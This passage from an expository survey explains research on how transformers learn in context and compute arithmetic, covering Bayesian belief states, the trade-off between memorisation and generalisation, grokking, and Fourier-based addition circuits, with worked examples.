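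### Belief states in the residual stream

If a model tracks the probabilities of hidden states, researchers should be able to find those probabilities inside it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for them in transformers trained on hidden Markov models. A belief state η lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. When token *x* arrives, the optimal update is

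η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probability of producing *x* while moving from each state to every state, including itself. Dividing by the sum of the entries makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two coins are the special case in which the state never changes. The belief starts at (0.5, 0.5), becomes (0.8, 0.2) after one H and about (0.94, 0.06) after a second H, then returns to (0.8, 0.2) after a T.

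With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. For one process that Shai and colleagues used, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. They fitted a linear map from the 64 dimensions of the final residual stream to the probabilities of the three states, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal. The pattern sharpened gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and checked it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so fitting the map does not by itself produce the fractal.

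In a second process, some of the 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The full set of beliefs appeared in the residual streams of all layers combined, but not in the final layer alone. Distances between the model's internal states followed the distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than they followed the differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The model therefore kept information about later tokens, although it was trained only to predict the next one. As with Akyürek and colleagues' probes, this does not show that the model uses the information.

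### The martingale test

For a large language model, nobody knows the true prior over its training text, so researchers cannot compute the right answer and compare. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a test that needs no such knowledge. It applies to data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. For these data, a Bayesian prediction must satisfy the martingale property:

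p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

In words, the prediction for a toss further ahead must equal the prediction for the next one. In the coin example, the next toss after H, H, T is heads with probability 0.68. If it is heads, the prediction for the following toss rises to about 0.765, and if it is tails, the prediction falls to 0.5. The average is 0.68 × 0.765 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68. Data the model generates itself contains no new evidence, so it should not change the prediction on average. If a model fails this test, its average prediction shifts just because it generated more text.

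Falck and colleagues gave six models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a series of observations and had each model continue the series many times. They compared the continuations with those of a standard Bayesian model. After 50 coin tosses, most models passed this test over the next 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common over the next 100. An accumulation of small errors may explain this. With a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

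Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the Bayesian reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short texts about patients with or without a symptom and a disease. In a further test with coin tosses, uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as observations increased, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B stayed closer to the Bayesian rate.

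Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian. Their test assumes that the order of the data is irrelevant, and their results do rule out the claim that these models handle such data as an ideal statistician would. This matters to anyone who relies on a model to fill in missing data. But the results don't establish the broader conclusion, because a model trained on human text should assign some probability to trends, alternation and deliberate patterns. A perfect Bayesian with those possibilities in its prior could also fail the test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also gone through instruction tuning, which changes the probabilities that ordinary training produces, and Falck and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the two models' weaker results on coins. All six models tested date from 2023 or earlier.

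Continuations can also reveal a model's prior. A model that assigns all its probability to a coin with a bias of 0.68 would make the same prediction after H, H, T as one that divides its probability between two possible coins. To distinguish such cases, Aswadi and colleagues had small transformers generate long continuations and recorded the share of heads in each. These shares are samples from the model's implicit prior if the prompt is empty, and from its posterior otherwise.

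For a transformer trained on coins with all biases equally likely, both distributions closely matched the exact answers. The method also worked for regression and Markov chains when the prompts came from the training tasks. With regression prompts from other tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither of the two Bayesian answers that Aswadi and colleagues considered. The model may have differed from both, or the method may have failed, because it relies on the same kind of consistency that Falck and colleagues tested. It is unknown whether the method would work on large language models.

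### Two levels of description

The Bayesian account mostly concerns which prediction is best, while the gradient-descent account mostly concerns the steps that produce it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) treats the two as complementary. In linear regression with normally distributed noise and coefficients, the Bayesian prediction is ridge regression, and a transformer can approach it by gradient steps. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, ridge regression with λ = 5 and one gradient step with η = 0.2 both predict 3.

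Ridge regression and the gradient step don't agree on every prompt. If both pairs are (1, 2), the same ridge regression predicts about 1.7 for the query 3, and the same gradient step predicts 1.2. A specific procedure can therefore differ from the Bayesian answer, and experiments can detect the difference. The weights that Ahn and colleagues derived for a single linear layer give it the lowest possible average error. Since the weights don't affect the posterior variance, they also give the layer its smallest possible Bayes gap. In that case, one gradient step is the layer's best approximation to Bayesian inference.

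Language models are sensitive to the order of examples. This is evidence against the hypothesis that in-context learning works like one gradient step on all the examples at once, and equally against the hypothesis that it works like a Bayesian predictor that ignores order. It is not evidence against Bayesian inference in general, because a prior over documents can make order matter. However, any consistent set of next-token probabilities is the Bayesian answer for some prior over whole texts, so calling a model Bayesian gives little information about it until someone specifies the prior independently. Feder and Urbanke could specify the prior because they generated the training data themselves.

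## When a model learns from the prompt instead of memorising

Training data contain a finite number of tasks, so a model can memorise them all and use the prompt only to identify which one applies. It can also learn a procedure that works on new tasks. Suppose the training data come from two coins, which land heads with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and the prompt then shows 100 tosses of a different coin, 60 of them heads. A model that has memorised the two coins gives heads a probability of almost exactly 0.8 on the next toss, because the tosses fit 0.8 far better than 0.2 and it has stored no other coin. A model that estimates the bias from the tosses gives 61/102, or about 0.6.

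Both answers are Bayesian but use different priors. On the two training coins, memorising the biases gives a lower training loss than the general procedure, though by less than 0.01 bits per toss in Feder and Urbanke's experiment. Models often learn the general procedure anyway, and sometimes lose it later.

### Bursts, rare items and changing labels

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. Their transformers read eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then had to label a ninth image. Every class of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could memorise the labels (in-weights learning). In some sequences, called bursty, the class of the ninth image also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model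 could copy the label from the context instead.

Two tests checked whether the model was using the context or its memory. The first used new characters, labelled 0 or 1 at random in each sequence, so the model could beat 50% accuracy only by using the context. The second used characters from training with their usual labels but left the ninth character's class out of the context, so the model had to rely on memory.

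A higher proportion of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened memorisation. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800, had the same effect. This is only partly because each class then appears less often, since a model with 1,600 classes still memorised more slowly after the same number of exposures to each class. Giving a class several possible labels, with one label per sequence, also helped. Words are similar in that they can have several meanings but usually keep one within a text. Using 20 people's drawings of each character instead of one fixed image made the task harder, but it hurt memorisation more than in-context learning.

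In these experiments a model learned one strategy or the other, whereas large language models do both. Chan and colleagues got both from one model by making some classes much more common than others, following a Zipf distribution:

p(class of rank r) ∝ 1/r^α

With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the most common class accounts for about 10% of the draws and the 10,000th for about one in 100,000. The model memorised the ten most common classes but never the rare ones, and it kept its in-context learning. When the distribution was more skewed, it lost in-context learning. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, although Chan and colleagues warn that the best value may depend on the training setup.

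LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of the same size never beat chance on the in-context test, which required them to connect an unfamiliar image to an arbitrary label. LSTMs did very well in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, but there they only had to pick out one of five familiar concepts.

### The number of training tasks

Regression makes it possible to count the tasks exactly. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on noisy linear functions with eight coefficients, always drawn from a fixed set of *M* coefficient lists. The Bayes predictor for such a set averages the stored lists wᵢ with weights

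pᵢ ∝ exp(−Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ · xⱼ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. In a case with one coefficient, suppose the set contains only 1 and 2.5, and the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4). The squared errors add up to 5 for the first and 1.25 for the second, so 2.5 gets about 1,800 times the weight, and the prediction for the query 3 is 7.5. Ridge regression, the Bayes predictor when the coefficients can take any value, predicts about 5.7.

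When trained on up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer model closely matched the Bayes predictor for its training set and did badly on new functions. With more tasks, its predictions differed more from that predictor's. It did much better on new functions, but slightly worse on the training tasks than it could have. With 32,768 tasks, it solved new functions about as well as ridge regression and clearly better than the Bayes predictor for those 32,768 tasks.

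Raventós and colleagues define the threshold by the effect of further training. Training on more data from the same tasks moved the model away from ridge regression when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, and towards it when there were 32,768 or more. A model trained on fewer tasks than the threshold can still generalise well after a given amount of training, which may be why Garg and colleagues needed only 10,000 coefficient lists.

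A model trained on more tasks than the threshold might not have trained long enough to memorise them. The researchers checked this by training a smaller model, with a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for four times as long, and the threshold did not move. They also considered whether the transformer had a blurred memory of its training tasks. They replaced each stored task in the Bayes predictor with a cloud of similar tasks and chose the best width for the clouds, but the transformer still did better than this predictor on new functions.

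In a larger model, the threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from about 16,000 tasks with 8 coefficients to about 65,000 with 32. The range of possible functions grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the training tasks can't cover it. The term "non-Bayesian" in the title refers only to the training set, not to the wider distribution from which the researchers drew the tasks.

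### Four algorithms for one sequence

Models trained on sequences can also differ in which statistics they take from the prompt. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sets of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains with ten states each. They could describe the models' behaviour with four algorithms.

| Algorithm | What it takes from the prompt | What it predicts from |
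|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | How often each token occurs | Stored chains with similar frequencies |
| Bigram retrieval | Which token follows which | Stored chains that best explain those transitions |
| Unigram inference | How often each token occurs | The same frequencies |
| Bigram inference | Which token follows which | The transitions counted in the prompt |

Bigram retrieval works best on the training chains, while bigram inference, the counting that statistical induction heads do, works best on new ones. To tell the algorithms apart, Park and colleagues shuffled the prompt, which changes only predictions that depend on order. They also checked whether the predictions were closer to the training chains than to freshly drawn ones.

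A weighted mixture of the four algorithms fitted the models' predictions almost perfectly, and the weights changed during training. With 64 chains, the model began with unigram inference, then switched to bigram inference. After about 1,000 steps it drifted towards bigram retrieval. The researchers fitted the weights on training chains only, but the mixture also predicted how performance on new chains would improve and then decline. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition probabilities from MLP neurons after the drift to retrieval, but not while bigram inference dominated.

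### In-context learning that disappears

Chan and colleagues had already seen in-context learning fade in some runs, but those runs included sequences that the model could solve only by memorising. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used only bursty sequences, so the context always contained the answer. It also continued most runs to 50 million steps, whereas the earlier project had stopped after 500,000. In-context accuracy rose and then fell, while memorisation slowly increased and the training loss kept falling.

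The loss can keep falling because it measures only the training tasks. On Markov chains, for example, counting transitions in a short prompt gives a noisy estimate of the probabilities, while a memorised chain gives the exact probabilities once the model has identified it. Memorising therefore lowers the loss even though the model becomes worse at chains outside the training set.

Adding layers had no consistent effect on the decline in in-context learning. More classes slowed the decline, as did a Zipf exponent of 1. With an exponent of 2, in-context learning never appeared. The number of classes mattered more than the number of images. With 256,000 images in total, in-context learning peaked higher and declined more slowly in a model trained on 12,800 classes of 20 images each than in one trained on 1,600 classes of 160. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline. Singh and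 colleagues call the phenomenon the opposite of grokking, in which a model generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

If memorising gives a lower loss, one has to explain why the general procedure comes first. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose that training favours simple solutions at first and accurate ones later. They treat a model's predictions as a mixture of a memorising predictor M and a generalising predictor G. The share of M is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

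η = γ N^(1−α) (L_G − L_M) − (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2

*N* is the number of training steps, and L_G and L_M are the two predictors' average losses on the training tasks. K_G and K_M are the predictors' complexities, measured by the size of the compressed code and data each one needs. K_M grows with the number of tasks because M's data include a list of them. α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to trained models.

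Early in training *N* is small, so the complexity term dominates and the model generalises. At η = −3, memorisation has a share of about 5%. As *N* grows, the lower loss of M counts for more, and at η = 3 the share is 95%. The switch happens at η = 0, after

N* = [(K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2 / (γ (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

steps. More tasks make M more complex and also reduce its advantage in loss. Suppose α is 0.5, and doubling the number of tasks doubles the difference in complexity and halves the difference in loss. The ratio in the brackets then quadruples, and the switch comes 16 times later. In experiments with a generalised version of the coin task, the delay did grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches came later than predicted.

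Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, image-style classification and the coin-like task, with 72 sets of 11 training runs. For regression, it explained an average of 97% of the variation in the models' predictions, which is impressive for a formula with three fitted numbers and no access to the weights. But compressed file size is only a rough guide to how hard a predictor is for a transformer to implement. In three classification settings, the researchers had to multiply the size of the generalising code by five to get a good fit.

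They also dispute the finding by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, further training only brings models closer to ridge regression. In their regression models, the distance to ridge regression kept shrinking, but the distance to the memorising predictor shrank faster. For example, if the distance to ridge regression falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the distance to the memorising predictor falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the model has moved closer to both, but relatively closer to memorising. They expect that, with enough training, such models would eventually move away from ridge regression too. They did not train any long enough to see this, and under their formula the switch can take arbitrarily long when the two predictors have nearly the same loss.

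### Separate circuits and two thresholds

A mixture of algorithms can describe a model's output even if the model has no separate part for each algorithm. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, looked for such parts in two-layer models trained on the same kind of Markov chains. They ablated one connection at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. They found that each of the four algorithms had its own circuit.

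Bigram inference used a statistical induction head. For bigram retrieval, the first attention layer again looked at the previous token, but the first MLP then turned each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector λ. The second attention layer averaged these vectors over the whole prompt:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

The second MLP combined φ with the current token to produce the stored probabilities for the next token. The researchers call φ a task vector and the whole circuit a task recognition head. λ has to be nonlinear, because the average of a linear representation would contain only token frequencies, not which token followed which.

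When Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector from a prompt generated by one chain into a prompt generated by another, the model predicted according to the first chain. Function vectors have a similar effect in language models. A task recognition head can also handle new chains if the vector is large enough and the training chains are varied enough, so this kind of circuit does not always memorise.

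The models' behaviour changed at two thresholds in the number of chains, and the two thresholds had different causes. Below about 94 chains, the models memorised without ever forming an induction head. Between 94 and roughly 7,000, the induction head formed first and later gave way to memorisation. Above 7,000, the models should keep generalising however long they are trained.

The lower threshold depends on a race between forming an induction head and memorising the chains. An induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Once one circuit predicts better, the model relies on it more and the other receives less of the training signal. With 94 chains, some of 64 seeds formed an induction head quickly and others never did, a split like the one between successful and failed runs that Zhao and colleagues found for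 addition. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and telling the model which chain it was reading, which speeds up memorisation, raised it about tenfold. These interventions are strong evidence for a race, because slowing the induction head changed neither the architecture nor the data.

The upper threshold seems to be a limit on capacity. In a simplified model of the retrieval circuit, removing one layer from the final MLP lowered the threshold tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation from the delay before memorisation, which grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where *K* is the number of chains. By this formula the delay is about 12 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 3,500. Extrapolating from the share of chains that the models memorised gives about 5,000 instead. If regression models have a similar limit, Raventós and colleagues could be right about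 large numbers of tasks even though memorisation continues for some time above their threshold.

### Shared parts

The two strategies can share circuits. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a two-layer model without MLPs. Each sequence had two labelled characters and a third to label. They found that by the end of training the model relied on both memory and context. It had memorised the third character's label, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong character.

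To see which strategy dominated, they swapped the two labels in the context. Early in training, the model gave the swapped label, which showed that it was learning from the context. At the end, it gave the original label, which showed that it was relying on memory. Both strategies were present for a long period in between.

The second-layer heads hardly changed during this transition. In both strategies, they attend to a label and copy it to the output. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token, as in an induction circuit, to attending to their own position. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, those checkpoints behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. When they fixed the first layer at a given checkpoint, the model's behaviour stayed almost constant from then on.

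This sharing helps explain why in-context learning appears at all if the model later stops using it. According to Singh and colleagues, in-context learning could not emerge quickly by itself in their setup and depended on the slow development of the final strategy, which needs the same copying heads. They call this mix of cooperation and competition "coopetition". In-context learning lasted when the third image was an exact copy of one in the context rather than another drawing of the same character, probably because the model could then match the images perfectly and remembering the label gave no further advantage.

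### Models trained on ordinary text

These experiments don't establish a task threshold for language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks, let alone count them. Text has the properties that favoured in-context learning in the image experiments, including words that appear in bursts, many rare words and words with several meanings. Its Zipf distribution may also help to explain why language models both store facts and learn from prompts. The link to language models rests on this resemblance, since Chan and colleagues did not vary these properties in real text.

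The evidence that in-context learning disappears also comes mostly from artificial data. In one test, Singh and colleagues replaced the images with token vectors from Meta's LLaMA models, and in-context learning again faded whenever it appeared, but the labels and sequences were still artificial. The in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues measured did not fade in models trained on text. But that score mostly reflects copying, which remains useful as long as texts keep introducing new names and phrases, so it doesn't show whether few-shot learning of a particular task could fade.

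The circuits have closer counterparts in language models, including induction heads. In the Pythia models, some induction heads turned into function vector heads, similar to how the small models reused heads. However, Gibson and colleagues note that nobody had traced a full circuit for task vectors in a large language model.

The effect of model size is the hardest result to apply to language models. In the experiments by Park and colleagues, wider models memorised more easily, and a fourfold increase in width meant that bigram inference needed 16 times as many chains. Greater capacity also raised the threshold in the small regression models. But in language models, few-shot learning usually improves with size. One possible reason is that developers train larger models on more text, which may contain more tasks, but experiments that change only model size cannot test this.

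## Arithmetic circuits

A model can memorise sums or learn a general procedure for them. For one kind of sum, researchers have traced the procedure to the model's weights. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. The numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock.

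The model trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training pairs), its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late generalisation called grokking.

### Adding numbers as angles

The trained model places each number on a circle and adds angles. For a modulus *p* and a whole number *k*, called the frequency, the embedding turns the number *a* into

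cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p

The attention heads and the MLP then combine the two inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights compare this angle with the angle of every candidate answer *c*:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The logit for *c* is a weighted sum of these cosines over several frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer.

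For p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the answer is 7 − 5 = 2. With k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 72° apart, which puts 3 at 216° and 4 at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first identity gives (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. These are the cosine and sine of 144°, the position of 2. The table shows the scores for every candidate, with a second frequency added.

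| Candidate *c* | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but adding a second widens that answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5. The extra frequencies matter much more with 113 candidates. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so adding the scores from the two frequencies rules it out.

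The identities require the model to multiply a function of *a* by a function of *b*. Attention can do this because the attention weights and the values they multiply both vary as waves in the inputs. In Nanda and colleagues' main model, two of the four heads computed such products, and the other two mostly amplified the input waves.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues found the waves by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. The embeddings made significant use of only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and later parts of the model used five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

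They also checked the identities directly. For frequency 14, the output weights read a direction in the MLP whose main terms were

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these come close. A single multiple of cos(w(a + b)) explained 93% of the variation along this direction. For the other nine directions (a sine and a cosine for each frequency), the figure was between 93% and 98%.

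Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything else lowered it by 70%, so the part outside the circuit was slightly harmful. Four more models with different seeds used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar algorithm in a network without attention and supports this with interventions on the weights.

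### Gradual progress before the jump

After identifying the circuit, Nanda and colleagues tracked its formation during training with two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss computed with only the five key frequencies in the logits, and it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed from the logits, and it rises as the model comes to depend on the circuit instead of memorization.

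| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall; the key frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall; accuracy on unseen pairs stays low |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | The weights shrink sharply and the loss on unseen pairs suddenly drops |

The circuit therefore forms gradually, and well before the jump. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution. On an unseen pair, the memorising weights still add to the logits, but in a way unrelated to the answer. If they favour a wrong answer by 5, the model stays wrong while the circuit's lead for the right answer grows from 1 to 4, and becomes right once that lead passes 5. Clean-up reduces the noise, so this happens sooner. Many unseen pairs become correct at about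 the same time, so accuracy jumps.

Changing the metric would not remove this jump, because the loss on unseen pairs also falls suddenly. But removing the noise reveals the earlier progress. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, the model did better on unseen pairs before it had discarded the memorised solution.

These measures are seriously limited as a way to forecast abilities because the researchers had to take apart the finished model to learn which frequencies to track. For modular addition, they could instead test all 56 frequencies and take the largest excluded loss, but they would still need to know that the solution uses frequencies. The measures also give no threshold at which the jump will occur. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) extends the approach to other modular operations and finds that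 the best indicator differs between addition and multiplication.

### Why the general circuit replaces the memorised one

A model that already gets every training pair right seems to have little reason to change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, find the reason in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The model minimises

prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

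where θ stands for all the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger logits for the right answers still reduce the prediction loss, but they require larger weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights, and training gradually shifts weight to the more efficient circuit.

Memorising needs more resources as the number of training pairs grows, while the general circuit needs the same amount for any number. Suppose memorising needs 1 unit per pair and the general circuit needs 2,000 units in total. Memorising then needs fewer units for 1,000 pairs, but the general circuit needs fewer for 4,000. Grokking also requires that the model learn the general circuit more slowly than it memorises. In a simulation where both circuits developed at the same speed, the loss on unseen data fell immediately.

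Varma and colleagues separately measured how large the weights must be for memorisation and for the general circuit. They trained models on random answers to get pure memorisation, and on large datasets to get almost only the general circuit. To produce logits of a given size, the memorising models needed larger weights as the dataset grew, but the general ones did not.

The theory also predicted that a model that had already grokked would lose its general ability if it then trained on too few pairs, because memorising would again incur a smaller weight penalty than generalising. The researchers observed this effect, which nobody had reported before, and called it ungrokking. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell to nearly zero once the dataset was smaller than a critical size. That size did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as expected if the strength affects both circuits equally. Near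 the critical size, at least 6 of 200 runs ended with partial generalisation.

These predictions are the best evidence for the theory because they came before the experiments. But grokking can also occur without weight decay, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits to some extent. They also don't explain why the general circuit develops more slowly.

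The same competition may explain why a weight penalty seemed to keep in-context learning from fading in Singh and colleagues' experiments, since induction is also a general procedure. A sharp jump is less likely in a language model, though, because it depends on having a fast, inefficient solution and a slow, efficient one with nothing in between. Varma and colleagues expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies.

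### Clocks and pizzas

Training doesn't always produce the same algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained models on addition modulo 59 and compared ordinary attention with attention fixed to be equal for both inputs. With ordinary attention, a model learned the algorithm described above, which they call the Clock. With fixed attention, a head can no longer multiply its inputs, and the model learned a different algorithm, the Pizza.

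The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the model only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which an MLP can easily compute, instead of products. The scores for each frequency are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

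Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks when the inputs are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where the lines meet. With p = 5 and k = 1, the pairs (3, 4) and (0, 2) both have the answer 2. The Clock gives that answer a score of 1 for both pairs, while the Pizza gives it 0.81 for the first and 0.31 for the second. Using several circles helps, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The Pizza model got 33% of sums right with only one circle left in its embeddings, and 91% with three.

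When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in that model's logits, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. They then varied how much of the normal attention pattern a model kept. Models that kept more tended to learn the Clock algorithm, and those that kept less the Pizza algorithm. Wider models needed more attention to learn the Clock algorithm, probably because width strengthens the MLP more than it strengthens attention.

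Many models used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer models that solved the task had circular embeddings, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Perfect accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which algorithm a model uses. These figures include models with weakened attention, so they don't show how common the Clock is in standard transformers. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a more abstract description that covers these different circuits.

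### Waves in pretrained language models

The last digit of a sum wraps round after 9, even though the sum itself doesn't. For example, 5 + 8 ends in 3. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for wave-like features in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They fine-tuned it to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.7% accuracy on new pairs.

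The strongest fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 helps identify the last digit. Slow waves cover the whole range of numbers and show roughly how large the answer is. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer promoted even numbers, another promoted numbers ending in 8, and most MLP layers promoted numbers close to 108. To test these roles, the researchers filtered waves out of the outputs of the attention and MLP layers.

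| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% accuracy | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs thus mainly estimate the size of the answer, and attention contributes more to computing the exact remainder. The errors fit this division. Without slow waves in the MLPs, answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Without fast waves in attention, answers were off by less than 6.

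The waves came from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition alone, from random weights, it developed no waves and reached only 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached 54%. It reached 100% with all five random seeds when they copied its number embeddings from a pretrained model and held them fixed. The small model therefore had enough capacity for this task but lacked a good representation of numbers. An ability that seems to require a larger model may sometimes require only a better representation, which larger models could be more likely to learn.

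GPT-J and Phi-2 had similar waves when prompted to add numbers without fine-tuning. The internals of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could not be inspected, but all their errors were multiples of 10. This is weak evidence for waves, because forgetting to carry a 1 produces the same kind of error.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent a number *a* using nine quantities: *a*, plus a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the combined shape a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

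To test it, they ran GPT-J on one sum and patched in the helix for a different first number. This raised the logit of the new answer by 7.2 on average at the best layer. Patching in the full internal state raised it by 8.3, and a standard nine-dimensional summary of that state by 6.1. The helix did worse than the standard summary on some other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5, so it probably isn't the model's whole representation of numbers.

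In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 carried the helices for *a* and *b* to the final token. MLPs 14 to 18 built the helix for *a* + *b*, and MLPs 19 to 27 turned it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a form of the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the first two helices into the helix for the sum. A model that represents every number as a helix would also represent the sum as one, even if it computed the sum another way.

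### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion from four models, which also included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They first used patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that matter for the four basic operations. When they replaced the output of every other part with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance, measured using the correct answer's logit. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the final position, and MLPs from layer 16 onwards produced the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were needed.

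Most of these neurons followed simple rules. For example, one was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and promoted the numbers in that range. No single rule determines the answer, but several together can. For 226 − 68, a rule for results between 150 and 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178. Adding a rule for results below 165 would leave only 158. An automatic test matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule, though it required only a 60% overlap between the problems that activated a neuron and those the rule covered.

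Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a single algorithm or a memorised table. They tracked the heuristics through training and found that they appeared early, gradually approached their final form, and explained most of the model's arithmetic even at early checkpoints. So they found no sign of the sequence seen in grokking, where a general circuit replaces an earlier memorised solution.

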